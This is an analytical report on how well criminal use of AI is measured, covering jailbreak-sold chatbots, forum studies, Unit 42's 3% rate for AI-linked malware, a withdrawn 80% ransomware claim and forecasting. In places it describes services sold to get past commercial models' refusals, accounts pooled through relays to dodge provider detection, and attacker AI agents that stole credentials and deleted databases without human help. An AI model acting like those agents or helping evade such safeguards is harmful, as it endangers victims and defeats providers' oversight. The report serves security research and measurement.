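Analysts can trace the model behind a product by reading the product's code, if they have it, or by watching the traffic between the product and its server. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the label "gpt-3.5-turbo" and a setting for a jailbreak. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT contained code that called two older OpenAI models, and both services stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. A provider that recognises such traffic in its own logs can also identify the seller's accounts, as Google did with Xanthorox.

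Complaints are useful but easy to miss. Lin's team found no reports of fraud on the adverts' own pages, but found complaints about WormGPT, FraudGPT and two other services in other discussions. The date of a good review also matters. Four services kept receiving good reviews during the study, and three of those had stopped working by March 2024. By then only four of the nine services the team had obtained were still running, yet 24 of the 25 adverts were still online. An analyst who counted adverts that month would have greatly overestimated the number of working products.

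Comparing adverts with incidents is the only one of these checks that can show operational use, but it works better for some tools than others. Ransomware leaves files and a ransom note that analysts can match to a seller's product. A phishing email doesn't show which chatbot wrote it, so criminals could use an AI writing tool against many victims without it ever appearing in an incident report.

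It helps to count talk, offers, sales and use separately. WormGPT had a lot of press coverage, an offer at €109 a month and 84 traced payments, but none of these researchers describes a victim. Even usage figures can mislead. Lin's team also found 198 free chatbots with malicious abilities on two public hosting sites. Those on one site averaged 10,603 uses each, against 3,846 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots there. But the site counted any use of a chatbot, and many of those users may only have been curious.

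### What criminals tell each other

Forum members have less reason to exaggerate when they discuss tools they aren't selling. Hughes and colleagues, from British universities including Cambridge, made the largest study of these discussions. They selected 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that matched a list of AI keywords. The list included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads had little to do with AI. Two researchers read about 3,200 of the threads closely.

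The team chose threads at random, by topic, and by using a small language model to pick out discussions of coding with AI. The model's selection was longer and more obviously relevant, but on its own it would have been badly misleading because it left out more common uses of AI. Security companies that pick striking adverts for their reports face the same problem.

The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with criminal chatbots. Forum members mostly asked for free access, speculated, or complained that the tools needed expert guidance to produce usable code. No more than 25 threads discussed WormGPT at any time. Experienced programmers found mainstream models helpful for ordinary coding. Outside programming, AI had more effect on spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

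The team then extended the data to July 2026. Forum members had adopted Claude in large numbers, overwhelmingly for routine programming for their illegal businesses. Offers of fake Claude access had also increased, so sellers were using a legitimate product's name to defraud other criminals.

ReliaQuest's review also found little interest in purpose-built criminal models, but it found forum members moving to uncensored models they could run themselves, because these refuse less and don't depend on a company's servers. Hughes and colleagues heard that such models were slower and much less useful. Both accounts make sense if people use a commercial model for requests that look innocent and a local one for the rest.

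Some forum members doubt AI altogether. Sophos saw them dismiss Anthropic's claims about its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and urge others to rely on their own skills. Other members feared losing work as malware developers. Sellers and employers were more enthusiastic, and since January 2026 Sophos had seen more posts seeking specialists to run AI for other criminals.

Counting posts is a poor substitute for reading them closely. Group-IB, a security company, reported that forum posts with AI keywords had risen 371% since 2019, and counted 23,621 first posts and 298,231 replies on AI abuse in 2025. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so discussion of AI has grown almost everywhere since 2019. These counts also don't distinguish adverts from complaints about them or links to news stories.

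### What the adverts miss

Criminals may get a lot from AI even if forum sellers can't be trusted, because using commercial AI tools directly would not produce an advert. Skilled groups have good reasons to stay off these forums, since an advert attracts the police, rivals and AI companies' investigators. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed groups and criminals were still using commercial models directly. One group linked to China pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI through a relay, which spreads the cost and can make each user harder to identify. Biasini likewise found attackers using ordinary coding assistants.

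Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join. They argue that if criminals had made a real breakthrough, a trade in tools and guides would have appeared there. That is reasonable to expect of a tool that many people could buy, but less so of a method that works best while few people know about it. In *Dark AI* (June 2026), the Russian security company BI.ZONE studied more than 7,400 underground posts and concluded that full automation of attacks was not yet attainable. In the same quarter, an attacker's agents needed little human help to carry out the six-hour credential theft that Google later described.

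A resold model can also be worth the money. Xanthorox's seller misled buyers about where the model came from, but TrendAI found that it wrote clear, effective code in response to requests that mainstream chatbots usually refuse. Lin's team found that two of the 2023 services could write malicious code that compiled and that the scanners on VirusTotal missed. A buyer who can't get past a commercial model's refusals may reasonably pay for a service without them.

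Some sellers no longer pretend to have their own model. AI companies give vetted security professionals accounts with fewer restrictions, and ReliaQuest found a seller offering such accounts for $140 and later for $600. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real. If they were, buyers would have had access to some of the strongest models available, with fewer refusals.

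## What share of AI-linked malware reaches real targets?

Unit 42's August 2026 study started with 405 files linked to AI and found 12 of them, or 3.0%, on customers' computers. Calculating such a rate requires a defined group of files and a count of how many reached a real target. Forum adverts, prompt logs and single samples don't provide both.

### How Unit 42 got from 405 files to 12

The 405 files came from VirusTotal, published research, and WildFire, a Palo Alto Networks service that runs suspicious files in isolation and reports what they do. Unit 42 included any file with AI in its function, delivery or branding, then searched two sets of customer records for each file's hash.

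| Records searched | Period | Files found | Share of 405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' computers running Cortex XDR, the company's protection software | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 | 3.0% |
| Files that customers' firewalls and computers forwarded to WildFire | June 2024 to June 2025 | About 15–20 | About 4% |

The WildFire search covers six more months and includes files that a firewall caught on the way in, so it unsurprisingly found a few more. Unit 42 also found that Cortex XDR had raised an alert for all 12 files on customers' computers.

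The other 393 files fall into three groups, though Unit 42 doesn't say how many are in each. The largest is research code and demonstrations, which often had signs of this, such as a dead ransom address. Security teams uploaded another group to test their own defences. The rest are ordinary malware with AI branding, which Unit 42 calls "real threats to the people who download them".

That description is hard to reconcile with the study's summary, which says that about 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Criminals probably used some of the AI-branded files against people who weren't Palo Alto Networks customers. The records show only that 393 of the files did not appear on any customer's protected computer during those seven months.

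### What the twelve files were

The 12 files belong to five malware families, and their links to AI vary a lot.

| Family | Files | What it is | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | 8 | Ransomware | A model probably helped write it |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | A fake recipe app that installs a backdoor | Unit 42 calls it a trojanized AI application |
| Oyster | 1 | A backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write delivery code |
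| Rhadamanthys | 1 | An information stealer | Earlier reporting tied it to an attack chain that used AI |
| Unnamed | 1 | A file posing as part of the security product 360 Total Security | Attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded lures |

Unit 42 lists eight FunkSec hashes but gives the number as seven in its text. The table uses eight because only that count brings the total to 12.

FunkSec is the only family with published evidence that AI helped write the malware. If only malware with such evidence counts, the rate is 8 out of 405, or 2.0%. For Oyster, Unit 42 makes a general statement about attackers but gives no evidence of AI in this particular file. It also cites a recipe finder app as proof that AI brands make effective lures, but doesn't explain how the app is connected to AI.

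Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running, so a forecaster interested in such calls should start from zero hits, not 12. How tightly that limits the true rate depends on how many of the 405 files make such calls, which Unit 42 doesn't report. With n such files and no hits, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for 10 files, 6% for 50 and 3% for 100.

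### Why a count of files is not a count of attacks

Recipe Lister was a single file, but it appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. One infected computer can set off many alerts, so that total isn't a count of attacks. The installer had a valid code signature at first, which made it look legitimate to some checks. Unit 42 doesn't say how many organisations the other 11 files reached. If each reached just one, and Recipe Lister reached 50, there would be 61 cases of a file reaching an organisation. Recipe Lister would account for 82% of them and FunkSec for 13%, although FunkSec makes up two thirds of the 12 files.

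The 3% figure therefore doesn't mean that AI-linked malware is rare on victims' computers, and one successful file can do more harm than hundreds that nobody sends.

The reverse problem arises when an attacker builds a new file for each victim. Suppose a gang attacks 50 companies, five of them Palo Alto Networks customers, with a slightly different build for each. If one victim, chosen at random, uploads its copy to VirusTotal, a search for that copy's hash has a one in ten chance of finding a match among the customers, even though the gang attacked all five.

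In *Browser-Only Ransomware*, a study from Check Point's research group, Bukhteyev (2026) expects AI-generated malware to shift from a limited set of reused families towards many disposable, one-off files. If that happens, a hash search would find a smaller share of attacks each year, even if the number of attacks rose.

The 405 files are also a small part of what researchers have collected. Bukhteyev's team examined nearly 3,000 files from about a year of public telemetry that it attributed to DeepSeek's models. It classed 1,383 of them, nearly half, as malicious or dangerous, based on VirusTotal detections or on reading the code. That share measures how much of the AI-written code in such collections is harmful, but not how much of the harmful code reached anyone. Arctic Wolf, using looser rules, matched 22,331 files. If Unit 42 had started with that many files and found the same 12, its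 rate would have been 0.05%.

### What the search could not have found

The endpoint records end in June 2025, fourteen months before Unit 42 published, so they can't include files that first appeared after June. PROMPTSTEAL reached Ukrainian officials in July 2025, QUIETVAULT reached developers in August, and ESET found PromptLock the same month. Unit 42 doesn't list the 393 files it failed to find, but it mentions AI-powered ransomware with a ransom address linked to Bitcoin's first block. That sounds like PromptLock, so the collection probably includes files too new for the search to find.

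The denominator should exclude files that could not have appeared in the records. The table uses invented shares to show how much excluding them could matter.

| Share of the 405 files that appeared after June 2025 | Files the search could have found | Rate with 12 hits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 3.0% |
| A quarter | About 304 | 3.9% |
| Half | About 203 | 5.9% |
| Three quarters | About 101 | 11.9% |

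OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026) summarises IBM X-Force's finding that the criminal group Hive0163 used AI-written malware in ransomware attacks in early 2026. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found more direct experimentation with AI in malware than a year earlier, though mostly at Levels 1 to 3 of its maturity model. It also describes criminals hiding password stealers in fake installers for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Recorded Future gives no count of AI-enabled malware, so its report shows the direction of change since the 3% figure but can't replace it.

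The records also cover only one vendor's customers, and someone who downloads a fake chatbot at home is unlikely to be among them. As a hypothetical example, if these customers encountered only one in three of the files that attackers used against real targets, the true figure would be 36 out of 405, or about 9%. Unit 42 published nothing that would let outsiders estimate the actual ratio.

The 3% figure could also be too high, because some of the 405 files came from WildFire, which receives files from the same customers whose records Unit 42 searched. A file that had reached a customer was therefore more likely to be in the collection.

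Security tests could also have added false hits. Unit 42 left out test accounts and judged all 12 files to be genuine attacker activity, but it doesn't say how it decided this. Check Point had published all eight FunkSec hashes, so a security team could have downloaded one of those files and run it on an ordinary work computer to see whether Cortex XDR would catch it.

It is hard to say whether these errors make 3% too high or too low overall. The two largest seem to be the late files and the single vendor, and both make 3% too low an estimate of the share of files that attackers used on real targets.

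### How precise the 3% is

Even without those problems, a count of 12 is small enough for chance to matter. A common way to show this is Wilson's 95% interval. For an observed share p among n files, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 hits in 405 files, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.1%. It allows only for chance and assumes that the files are independent random draws from all AI-linked malware. The files aren't independent, because eight of the 12 hits are builds of one program, and if one build reaches customers, the others are more likely to as well.

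An analyst could count programs instead of files, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many programs the collection contains. If each of the other 393 files were a separate program, the share would be 5 out of 398, or 1.3%, with an interval from 0.5% to 2.9%. If they were builds of only 100 programs, it would be 5 out of 105, or 4.8%.

Cortex XDR's perfect detection record also doesn't establish a low miss rate. If it misses a share m of such files, the chance of 12 alerts out of 12 is (1 − m)^12. That chance is still 5% when m is 22%, so a true miss rate of up to about 22% fits the data. Treating the 12 files as five tests, one for each family, raises the limit to about 45%. Because the collection came from known malware, the test didn't measure detection of files that no researcher had identified.

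Unit 42's study doesn't measure how often AI-linked malware succeeds. Most of the 393 files were never used in an attempted attack, so they aren't failed attacks. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) nevertheless treats the result as a finding about how well the malware works. Unit 42 encourages this reading by concluding that malware authors have not managed to use AI to deploy malware against defended networks.

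The study also has no comparison group of ordinary malware. Most files on VirusTotal, with or without AI, never reach any particular company's customers. If 3% of ordinary malware files also turned up on these computers, AI would appear to make no difference, whereas a figure of 0.5% would mean that AI-linked files were reaching customers six times as often as ordinary malware. Unit 42 could make this comparison with its own records by choosing ordinary files from the same sources and months.

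### Using the rate on a single file

A base rate is most useful when the clues about a new file are ambiguous. Suppose the file comes from a collection like Unit 42's, in which 12 of 405 files are operational, so its chance of being operational is about 3% before anyone examines it. An analyst then finds that it contacts a server on a hacked website. If half of operational files do this but only 5% of the others do, an operational file is ten times as likely to do it.

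The file also contains a cryptocurrency address that has received payments. If half of operational files and 10% of the others have such an address, the ratio is five. These rates are invented, and the table rounds to whole files.

| Files in the collection | Operational | Not operational | Share that is operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 12 | 393 | 3% |
| Those that contact a hacked website | 6 | 20 | 23% |
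| Those that also have a paid address | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The probability that the file is operational is only 23%, even though the server clue is ten times as likely to appear with an operational tool. Non-operational files are so common that the small share of them with the clue still outnumbers the operational files with it. An analyst who forgot the base rate might instead arrive at 10/11, or 91%.

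The 60% figure assumes that, among non-operational files, those that contact a hacked website are no more likely than the rest to contain a paid address. That is often false, because a company that imitates a real gang's malware for testing may copy both the gang's server address and its payment address. If 30% of the non-operational files that contact a hacked website also had a paid address, instead of 10%, the figure would be 34%. If the two clues always appeared together, the address would add no information and the figure would stay at 23%.

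The starting rate matters as much as the clues. The next table applies the same two clues, treated as independent, to several starting rates.

| Starting rate | Where it comes from | After the server clue | After both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Low end of the interval | 15% | 46% |
| 3.0% | Unit 42's result | 23% | 60% |
| 5.1% | High end of the interval | 35% | 73% |
| 11.9% | Three quarters of the files appeared too late | 57% | 87% |

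Uncertainty about dates affects the result more than uncertainty from chance. If an analyst reports "60%" without giving the starting rate and the assumed strength of each clue, readers lack most of what they need to check it.

The 3% also applies only to files drawn from collections like this one. It is a reasonable starting estimate for a file found by searching VirusTotal for AI code, but not for one recovered from a hospital after a break-in, which has already reached a real target.

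### The withdrawn 80% figure

Unit 42's method probably misses attacks, whereas *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) counted far too many. The paper attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to attackers who use AI. Its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", went further by describing the attacks themselves as AI-driven. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at the company Safe Security.

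The paper classifies eight ransomware gangs, including LockBit, RansomHub and FunkSec, as AI users and counts every attack by those gangs as an attack by an AI user. That gives 2,272 attacks (815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74), or 80.83% of 2,811. The paper doesn't show that AI played a part in any particular attack.

The denominator also appears to be wrong. The paper describes 2,811 as the total number of ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024, but the figure matches the attacks of just ten gangs in 2024 alone. A later table gives yearly totals for these gangs, which are the same eight plus Play and Medusa. In 2024, Play had 340 attacks and Medusa 199, and adding these to the eight gangs' 2,272 gives exactly 2,811. The table's heading calls all ten gangs "AI associated", and by that standard the share would have been 100%.

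The evidence about individual gangs is thin. The paper counts Akira's 314 attacks from 2024, but the web page it cites has a title predicting that the gang is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". FunkSec has the best published evidence of AI use, and its 74 attacks are 2.6% of the 2,811. This is close to Unit 42's 3%, but that figure is a share of files, not of ten gangs' attacks.

The paper also treated ordinary automation as AI. It called WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, examples of AI-powered attacks, and credited the Emotet malware with "AI-like features". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that Emotet had not existed for many years. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes him calling the findings "almost complete nonsense". He said he monitored many of the gangs and that the claim about their AI use was untrue as well as unsupported.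 Marcus Hutchins, who had also criticised the claims about PROMPTFLUX, mocked the paper's title and methods.

MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. The school also removed references to the paper from Church's article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but the paper had presented its 80% figure as a measurement.

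By then the number had spread. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) had reported that 80.83% of the incidents were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical", treating a label applied to gangs as a claim about each of their attacks.

The same method would inflate the rate for almost any group. APT28 is on the paper's wider list of attackers who use AI, and it probably sent PROMPTSTEAL to Ukrainian ministries, but counting every APT28 intrusion as an AI attack on that basis would be just as wrong. If all attackers now use AI for something, as Google's John Hultquist assumes, the method would always give 100%. A useful rate has to count only attacks in which investigators found that AI was used.

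### How an incident monitor counts demonstrations

Public incident databases seem to offer another way to estimate this share, since they list many cases and sort them by harm. The OECD's monitor separates hazards, such as PromptLock, from "AI incidents", in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. This is close to the distinction between experimental and operational use, although a blocked attack might be operational without causing harm.

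The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that gathers clusters of news articles about the same event. A language model labels each event from a summary, then labels each article separately. If the article labels differ, the event gets the most common one. The OECD says that it doesn't independently verify the news reports and that its list probably covers only some of the world's incidents and hazards.

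The OECD entry for PromptLock correctly labels the university prototype a hazard, but by a narrow margin. Of the five articles listed, the model classified three as hazards and two as incidents. One of those two, from the South African broadcaster eNCA, reported the discovery of the first AI-powered ransomware. The model's explanation was that the program "directly causes harm through cybercrime", which treats what the program was built to do as something that had happened. If the model had classified one more of the five as an incident, the monitor would have recorded a laboratory demonstration as a harmful event.

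Two other entries show what happens when the vote goes the other way or the source isn't about a single event.

| Entry | What the source described | Label |
|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | A university prototype | Hazard |
| Ransomware that runs in a web browser | An incomplete sample and a researchers' demonstration | Incident |
| A 389% rise in ransomware victims | A security company's annual report | Incident |

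OECD's *AI-Generated In-Browser Ransomware Technique Emerges via DeepSeek* (2026) is wrong to cite "evidence of actual threat actors attempting such attacks". Bukhteyev, who did the research, found no evidence that attackers had adopted the technique. The sample that inspired it was unfinished, and his team built the working version under controlled conditions. Somebody had apparently asked a model for a malicious tool, which may explain the error, but that request produced a broken program and wasn't an attack.

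OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026) records a report by the security company Fortinet as a single incident. The rise in victims may be real, but the entry attributes it to criminals' use of tools such as WormGPT and FraudGPT without saying how anyone established that AI caused it. Sellers have put both names on later products, so criminals may well have used something called WormGPT, but that alone is far from enough to explain a near fivefold rise in ransomware victims.

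The monitor also lists attacks that harmed real victims. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes an AI agent that broke in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent stole credentials, then encrypted or deleted records in working databases without human help. The monitor gives this single attack one entry, the same as Fortinet's report on a whole year of ransomware.

Dividing the monitor's incidents by its total entries would therefore not give the share of AI malware that reaches victims. The result would depend on how many articles journalists wrote, how a model processed them and whether a company released its annual report that month. The entries are still useful for finding cases. To get a rate from them, an analyst would have to check each entry's original source, separate demonstrations from attacks, and count the victims it names.

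## How should these rates enter forecasts of AI risk?

A forecaster could misuse even a reliable figure for the share of AI-linked malware that reaches real targets. A forecast of AI risk may concern how often attackers use AI, how much harm AI adds, or when attackers first manage something new with it, such as a break-in that no person directs. Unit 42's 3%, whatever its flaws, is evidence about how often attackers use AI, but it is consistent with almost any answer to the other two questions.

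The harm AI adds depends on both how many attacks use it and how much it changes each one. Suppose 10,000 attacks in a year would each hit one victim without AI. If 3% of them use AI and each of those hits ten victims as a result, the total rises 27%, to 12,700 victims (9,700 + 300 × 10). If all of them use AI, but only to write slightly better emails that bring in 1% more victims, the total rises 1%. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that attackers' operations "have benefited" from AI, which could describe either a 1% gain or a tenfold one.

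When a new capability first appears depends mostly on the number of attempts. If a share p of tools have the capability and attackers build n tools, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% for 100 tools, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. A low rate therefore doesn't imply that the first case is far off if attackers are building many tools.

### A better-measured comparison

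Software flaws provide a much longer record of how often attackers adopt a known method of attack. Disclosed flaws usually get a public identifier called a CVE, so analysts can count them and check how many have been used in attacks.

Only a small share of published vulnerabilities (CVEs) are known to have been exploited, though the exact figure varies. The security startup Root Evidence, in *The Vulnpocalypse Report* (2026), counted 253,912 CVEs from 2018 to July 2026 and found confirmed exploitation of 3,769, or 1.48%. Bettini (2026), announcing a report by the company VulnCheck, put the share at 1% for 2025, a year in which the amount of public proof-of-concept code rose significantly. Empirical Security, whose co-founder helped create the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), gives about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The highest figure is two and a half times the lowest, perhaps because the companies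 differ in what they accept as proof of exploitation and how long they wait for it.

EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, as Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* explains. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a test of how well the system ranks exploited flaws above unexploited ones. A perfect ranking would score 1.0, and a random one would score about 0.025, the base rate of 1 in 40. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. Information about a particular flaw therefore predicts exploitation far better than the base rate alone. Forecasters have no equivalent for AI tools, because nobody has a large set of past tools with known outcomes to learn from.

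The label "exploited" is also a poor guide to how much harm a flaw causes. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws were each seen in no more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% hit more than one firm in ten. A status such as "Observed in operations" could likewise cover both rare and widespread use.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with its figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The number of published flaws grew sharply over the same period, so the share exploited early fell even though attackers had not slowed. Something similar could happen with AI malware. If students and security teams publish ten times as many prototypes, the share that reaches victims will fall even if attackers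 do the same as before.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most basic difference is that CVEs are assigned to flaws reported under common rules, while no public register records every AI-enabled tool. Researchers decide what to collect, which is why Unit 42's and Arctic Wolf's totals are so far apart.

Software flaws and attack tools also spread differently. A serious flaw may be in software that thousands of companies already run, and any attacker who reads about it can try to exploit it. PROMPTFLUX seems to have had one author, who could lose interest. This suggests that AI prototypes are used at a lower rate than flaws are exploited. But an attacker can copy PromptLock's design without using its code. A count of files would still list PromptLock as never used, whereas a CVE counts as exploited no matter who attacks it or what code they use.

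A software flaw usually becomes less useful to attackers as companies install the fix, but a program that calls an AI model may become more useful without any work from its author as the model improves. PROMPTFLUX was set to use the latest release of Gemini, so a better model could have given it better replies. The chance of attackers using an old AI tool might therefore rise over time, at least while the provider keeps answering the tool's requests.

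For these reasons, the 1% to 2.5% range is a poor number to use in a forecast about AI malware. It does support the more general expectation that most publicly known attack methods go unused, and that a low rate of use is normal even for methods that work.

### What a short watch misses

Some tools that look unused today are simply new. Statisticians call this censoring: the records end before the event has had time to happen.

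Suppose attackers eventually use 10% of tools, and half of those are first used within 12 months of discovery. If the monthly chance of first use is constant for the tools that attackers will eventually use, the share of all tools seen in use within t months of discovery is 10% × (1 − 0.5^(t/12)).

| Months of watching | Share of tools seen in use |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 2.9% |
| 12 | 5.0% |
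| 24 | 7.5% |
| 36 | 8.8% |

An analyst who stopped watching after three months would report 1.6%, less than a sixth of the true figure. If every tool needed at least six months of further development before an attack, the same analyst would report 0%.

Estimating eventual use from an early finding is harder, because the analyst has to assume a delay. If 1.6% of tools have been used after three months, a median delay of 3 months implies that attackers will eventually use 3.2% of them. A median of 12 months implies 10%, and 24 months implies about 19%. The same finding fits all three delays, and the only way to choose between them is to keep watching the same tools.

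Growth adds another distortion. In a collection that grows quickly, most tools are young. If the number of tools doubles every D months and the median delay is M months, the share seen in use so far is the eventual share × D/(D + M). Keep the eventual share at 10% and the delay at 12 months:

- If the collection doubles every 12 months, analysts see 5.0% in use.
- If it doubles every 6 months, they see 3.3%.
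- If it doubles every 3 months, they see 2.0%.

The rate fell from 5% to 2% only because people were producing tools faster, but a reader could take the drop as a sign that attackers were losing interest.

Newer tools have had less time to reach a victim, so analysts can group tools by the month they were discovered and compare the groups at the same age. VulnCheck does something close to this for software flaws, and marks the groups that are too recent for a final count. For AI malware, an analyst could compare the tools found in early 2025 and early 2026 by how many had reached a victim within twelve months of discovery. The figure for the 2026 group would not be ready until 2027.

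### Google's judgement, November 2025 to November 2026

Forecasters without good rates often turn to a well-placed observer's overall judgements. Google is one of the best placed, and it has revisited the subject every few months.

The table below pairs each headline judgement with a qualification. The first three rows come directly from Google Threat Intelligence Group. The September row follows Mitchell's *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (2026). The November 2026 row combines Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) with comments by Hultquist that Mancini (2026) reported for the news site The Hill.

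| Date | Headline judgement | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A "new operational phase of AI abuse" | Malware that calls models is "still nascent" |
| February 2026 | No "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed groups and influence campaigns | Google expects more testing of AI-enabled malware |
| May 2026 | "Industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers | AI methods for disguising malware are "often experimental" |
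| September 2026 | Attackers are moving from prompts to agents | The shift is incremental, and Google has seen no fully autonomous zero-day pipeline used on real targets |
| November 2026 | "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" | Attackers do not rely on "groundbreaking methods" |

The judgements are more consistent than the headlines suggest, because they concern different things. The headlines alternate between growing alarm and reassurance, but the November 2025 judgement was about malware, and the February 2026 one was about what state-backed groups and propagandists had achieved. The February statement did not cover criminals, who were behind the most striking case in the May report, a zero-day exploit that Google believes a model helped to develop.

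The November 2026 report is also consistent with Google's statement in September that it had not seen attackers automate the whole path from finding a zero-day to using it. The report's central framework, exploit_agent, starts from flaws that the maker has already fixed rather than from zero-days. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, notes that such flaws come with code changes, release notes and public research, which makes them much easier for a model to work from.

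Google's view of attackers' methods has barely moved, and most of the change is in how much of the work AI does.

### How much of that is change in the world?

Some of the shift from experimentation to operational use is clearly a change in what attackers did, not just in how Google described it. An attacker's agents carried out the six-hour credential theft, and HexStrike went from a trial in Google's February report to deployment against Asian companies in May.

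The scale of use has probably grown too. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploit code. That volume can fairly be called industrial, but it is a count of prompts, not attacks. The same report found that attackers, like other users, most commonly use models for research and troubleshooting. It also described attackers trying out agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which is experimental use.

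Other parts of the sequence look like changes in wording. According to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals*, Google wrote in September 2026 that attackers had, over the past quarter, "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions" and brought AI into several stages of an attack. Ten months earlier, it had reported that state-backed groups were using Gemini at every stage. Agents are a real difference between the two reports, but a reader who counted each announcement as a new step would count some steps twice.

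Even Google's own accounts of 2025 differ, and a forecaster could cite either one. *AI risk and resilience*, Google's look back at 2025, calls a move towards "highly autonomous and adaptive attacks" the critical development of that year. Google's February 2026 report, which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes productivity gains. In it, Google mentions a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, but says it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild".

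Google's February statement covers only what Google could see, and its first sighting of something can come well after the first case. Anthropic detected a suspected Chinese state group running intrusions through Claude Code in September 2025, months before Google wrote that it had seen no such use. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group also wrote that its understanding of how misuse turns into real operations had improved during the quarter, so some of the links it reported may have been new only to Google. Google later found exploit_agent because the attackers had left a server exposed, and a more careful operator with the same tool would not have appeared in the November report.

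VulnCheck's data on exploited flaws clearly shows how better recording can look like more attacks. The number of exploited flaws rose significantly from 2024, but VulnCheck links much of the rise to three companies that began assigning many more CVEs to flaws in plugins for WordPress, a popular website system. Attackers may have been exploiting plugins at much the same rate before, when fewer of the flaws were recorded.

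A figure in *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) is harder to judge. Attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, against an average of about eight a month a year earlier. If zero-days arrived independently at eight a month, a month with 21 or more would occur about once in 10,000 months, so chance is a poor explanation. But one attacker can use several zero-days in a single campaign, and a writer looking for a striking number will choose an unusual month. Defenders using AI may also be catching zero-days they would once have missed. The figure doesn't show that attackers found the flaws with AI, and it covers a month after the half-year in which VulnCheck found early exploitation steady.

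A repeated count with fixed rules would separate these explanations better than headlines would. Mandiant, for instance, could run the same checks every quarter and report the share of its investigations in which responders found traces of an AI agent. If responders only started looking for agent logs this spring, Mandiant would need to say so too.

### Observed use or capability tests?

Security researchers have good reasons to anchor on observed use. Predictions of sudden change in computer crime have often been wrong, and the withdrawn 80% ransomware figure shows how easily a bad number spreads. Root Evidence found that less than 2.2% of new flaws had confirmed exploitation in every full year from 2018 to 2025, although the yearly number of new flaws grew 2.5 times. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, which is roughly the overall rate.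 On this evidence, AI has helped people find many more flaws but has not led to a flood of attacks on them.

That argument is weaker than it looks. With 14 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so AI-found flaws might be noticeably more or less attractive to attackers than others. Most of them are probably recent, so censoring is a problem here too, since some may be exploited later. More importantly, the count includes only reported flaws, and criminals who find flaws with AI have every reason to keep quiet, so it mainly covers what defenders found. VulnCheck also points out that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with AI, had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had become published CVEs. That could mean that most findings don't matter, or that many are still waiting to be published.

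People who rely on capability tests treat observed use as a lagging indicator, because an attacker has to adopt a new method, a victim has to notice, and an investigator has to publish. Google reported the six-hour theft at least ten weeks after it happened. Testers can evaluate a new model before attackers have access to it.

They can also point to the forecasting record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that taking what these executives expected within six months and allowing six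 to eighteen months for it would have produced good forecasts.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an earlier comparison, found a similar gap in hacking tests. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of practice hacking exercises, but nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved). Cybench is only one benchmark in one year, but it is the closest to this subject.

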